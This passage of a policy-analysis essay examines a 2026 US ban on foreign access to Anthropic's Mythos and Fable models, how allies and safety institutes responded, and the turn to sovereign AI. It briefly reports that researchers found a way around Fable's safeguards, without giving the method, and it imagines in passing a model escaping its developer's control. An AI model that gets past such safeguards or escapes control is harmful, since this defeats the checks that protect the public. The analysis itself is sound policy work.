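The most specific explanation is that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the method exposed only routine abilities and that several weaker models could find the same flaws. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing the problem down, but it named the models it had tested,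 including a Chinese one that anyone could download, so others could check the claim.

Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, lists two other theories for the ban. One is that Anthropic had angered the White House by giving a South Korean telecoms company access without permission. The other is that the ban continued a dispute over Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The second theory became less convincing as a full explanation two weeks later, because OpenAI had no such dispute with the Pentagon but still limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request (Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

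The ban lasted 18 days.

- On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations.
- On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.
- Foreign members of Glasswing had to wait longer for Mythos 5, while Anthropic and the government agreed on who could have it.

In return, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to new models, prompt warnings about serious safeguard failures, and computing power for official research. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the two weeks of work had ensured "alignment" with American interests.

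Allied governments seem to have had little influence on Washington's decisions. Britain and the EU lobbied for exemptions from the US directive, but *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* (Chandler, 2026) cites reports that Washington would not grant Britain one. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the directive ended the offer within days.

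Samsung, SK Hynix, SK Telecom and South Korea's internet security agency joined Glasswing about ten days before the ban. SBS Star's *South Korea on Alert as U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* reports that none had yet put the model to practical use.

The directive also contradicted a principle the White House had just set for itself. A national security memorandum of 5 June required agencies to make sure that no company could switch off an AI system on which American forces depend. A week later, as Just Security observes, the government made Anthropic cut off allies who were using Mythos to find flaws in critical systems.

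### What the ban did to the safety institutes

The institutes founded from 2023 onwards depend on companies' consent for access, and the June ban showed that the American government can withdraw that access even when a company consents. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its release, but the directive applied to the institute's foreign staff as it did to other foreign nationals.

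In July, representatives of national safety institutes met in Seoul and asked Washington to share relevant information earlier the next time it planned restrictions like those on Mythos. In an interview for *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026), Kim Myuhng-joo, head of the South Korean institute, said he feared that American and Chinese controls would leave other countries at a strategic disadvantage. The institutes' request was modest, which suggests they thought they had little leverage.

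Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute in September. According to TNW's summary of the *Financial Times* report, comparable American organisations did receive the model, and British officials feared that American companies were falling into line with the Trump administration. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, concluded that any national strategy relying on the institute for more than two years "is unserious". That conclusion is too strong for the evidence so far, because the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only a week earlier, and Anthropic has not explained its decision.

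The EU's experience doesn't yet show that legal powers work better. In September its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5, but not the newer 5.1. The AI Office had gained its enforcement powers a month earlier, so the threat of enforcement may have helped. But Anthropic had been willing to give the EU access in June, before the office had those powers.

### The turn to sovereign AI

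Within three days of the US ban on foreign access to Anthropic models, politicians and commentators in India, Europe and elsewhere were again arguing for sovereign AI (Whitford, Patel and Newman, *US embargo reignites global sovereign AI push after Anthropic models shut down*, 2026). Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a nation that depends on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". Experts quoted in The Korea Times' *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (2026) argued that South Korea also needs sovereign AI.

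Most of the programmes were older than the ban. South Korea had begun distributing chips from a national pool of 10,000 in March, according to the Korea Economic Institute (2026), and had published the first evaluation of its own foundation models in January. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, mentions a European package on technological sovereignty and a plan by BAE Systems, Thales UK and other companies for a "fully sovereign" British frontier model. Both appeared at about the time of the ban but could not have been designed in a few days. The ban gave supporters of existing plans a vivid argument, and it may yet bring those plans more money.

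Governments also kept trying to get the American models. South Korea signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic on 18 June, during the ban, according to OraCore's *South Korea and Anthropic deepen AI safety ties*. At the end of the month, Herald Business described Seoul as still racing for access to the latest models, without clear results. This was sensible hedging, because a national model might take years and the banks needed protection that summer.

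A sovereign model probably would not have solved the problem that Mythos raised. CEPS puts the delay between a frontier ability and its freely available equivalent at about six months, and sees that as time for defenders to prepare. If a national model is also six months behind, it arrives at the same time as the attackers' version and gives defenders no head start. It would still protect a country against being cut off altogether. Researchers at the University of Surrey recommended that governments negotiate guarantees of access with one another instead of relying on commercial contracts, invest only in what a mid-sized country can afford, and continue to pay for basic security. The guarantees would last only as long as Washington was willing to keep them, but they would at least give it more to lose from a sudden ban.

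### Which explanation fits

Earlier fears of catastrophe do not explain how these seven governments reacted. A British prime minister had warned in 2023 that humanity might lose control of AI, and Britain had the best-funded safety institute, yet it added no requirements for banks. The Trump administration had spent 2025 playing down safety, but it imposed the only binding limit that any of the seven placed on the models.

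A good argument that beliefs mattered is that Mythos changed them. The order of 2 June, which included classified tests and a cybersecurity clearinghouse, came eight weeks after the announcement, and Anthropic says it worked with officials on the approach for most of that time. A government that had dismissed such dangers apparently took them more seriously once it could see what a model did. But in that case the new evidence mattered, and earlier beliefs were a poor guide to what the government would do. Industry still had some influence, since lobbying reportedly cut the voluntary pre-release testing period from 90 days to 30, according to Chatham House.

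| Explanation | What we would expect | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier fear of catastrophe | Britain does most, the United States least | Poorly |
| Access to the model, and control over it | Countries without access seek it or build alternatives; only the United States can restrict it | Well from May onwards |
| Size of the financial sector | Britain, the United States and China do most | Poorly |
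| Existing rules and cyber agencies | Countries with suitable rules reuse them | Well for the first weeks |

Existing rules best explain how governments reacted in the first weeks. Britain and Canada had detailed rules on how banks should withstand cyberattacks, so their regulators could tell firms to apply them faster. The EU had a law for general-purpose models and described its response in that law's terms. South Korea had a rule that hindered defence against cyberattacks, and it is the only one of these governments known to have changed its security rules for banks in response. It already had capable agencies, so a shortage of them can't explain why it planned more new bodies than Britain or Canada.

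The size of a country's financial sector is a worse explanation for how its government responded. London is one of the world's largest financial centres and China has the world's largest banking system, but neither the British nor the Chinese government disclosed creating anything new. Katayama argued that an attack on a bank can destroy confidence in the whole financial system, while an attack on a logistics firm does not have that effect. This applies in every country with banks, so it can explain why financial authorities led the response almost everywhere, but not why their responses differed.

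Access to the model explains the later reactions. The EU and South Korea spent May and June asking for it. Britain's institute had tested the model in April, so Britain had less to ask for until the ban put it in the same position as the others. American banks also wanted access. Michelle Bowman, a vice chair of the Federal Reserve, said banks of all sizes had "expressed concern about access to the Mythos model", according to GARP (2026), an association of risk managers. Only the United States could order Anthropic to withdraw a model worldwide, whatever other governments believed about the danger. Britain might have been just as willing to restrict Mythos but had no means of doing so.

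Rivalry with China does not explain the ban well. A measure aimed at China would not have needed to cover British testers or Canadian banks, and Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called it "baffling" that the same government was loosening controls on the sale of advanced chips to China. Imitation is a better explanation for governments' responses in the spring. Japan borrowed its idea from Glasswing, and Katayama said that finance ministers had already discussed the threat at the G7, the G20 and the International Monetary Fund. Those conversations probably account for some of the similarity between national responses.

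Older beliefs had an indirect effect through the institutions founded on them. Sunak founded the British institute because he feared losing control of AI, and its evaluation of Mythos helped OSFI, Canada's bank regulator, assess a cyber threat. OSFI listed the evaluation among the sources for its bulletin to banks. In Washington, the testing office founded by Biden's administration examined Fable's old and new safeguards during the ban. Anthropic says the testers found both extraordinarily strong, which presumably made it easier for the government to back down.

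### The limits of one case

The governments in this comparison had different information about Claude Mythos. British officials could test the model, Canadian officials could read the British results, and Chinese officials had to rely mostly on what Anthropic published. If Britain reacted more calmly than South Korea, that may be because it had better information rather than a different view of AI. Access depended on alliances and on Anthropic's choices, so it is very hard to separate the effect of access from the effect of a country's relations with the United States.

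Seven governments are too few to distinguish between four or five overlapping explanations. Britain, for example, had a strong safety institute, early access, a large financial sector and detailed cyber rules, so its mild response fits at least two of them. The comparison also gives more weight to financial regulators, who publish dated statements, than to intelligence and cybersecurity agencies, which often act in secret, so any of the seven governments may have done much more than it announced.

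Mythos also tested how governments respond to only one kind of threat, cyberattacks. A wave of attacks on banks and hospitals could cause a catastrophic collapse of vital systems, but officials already knew how to think about hackers and had agencies to deal with them. They would have fewer existing rules to reuse if a model escaped its developer's control or helped someone make a biological weapon. Their earlier beliefs about AI might then matter more, because they would have little else to go on.
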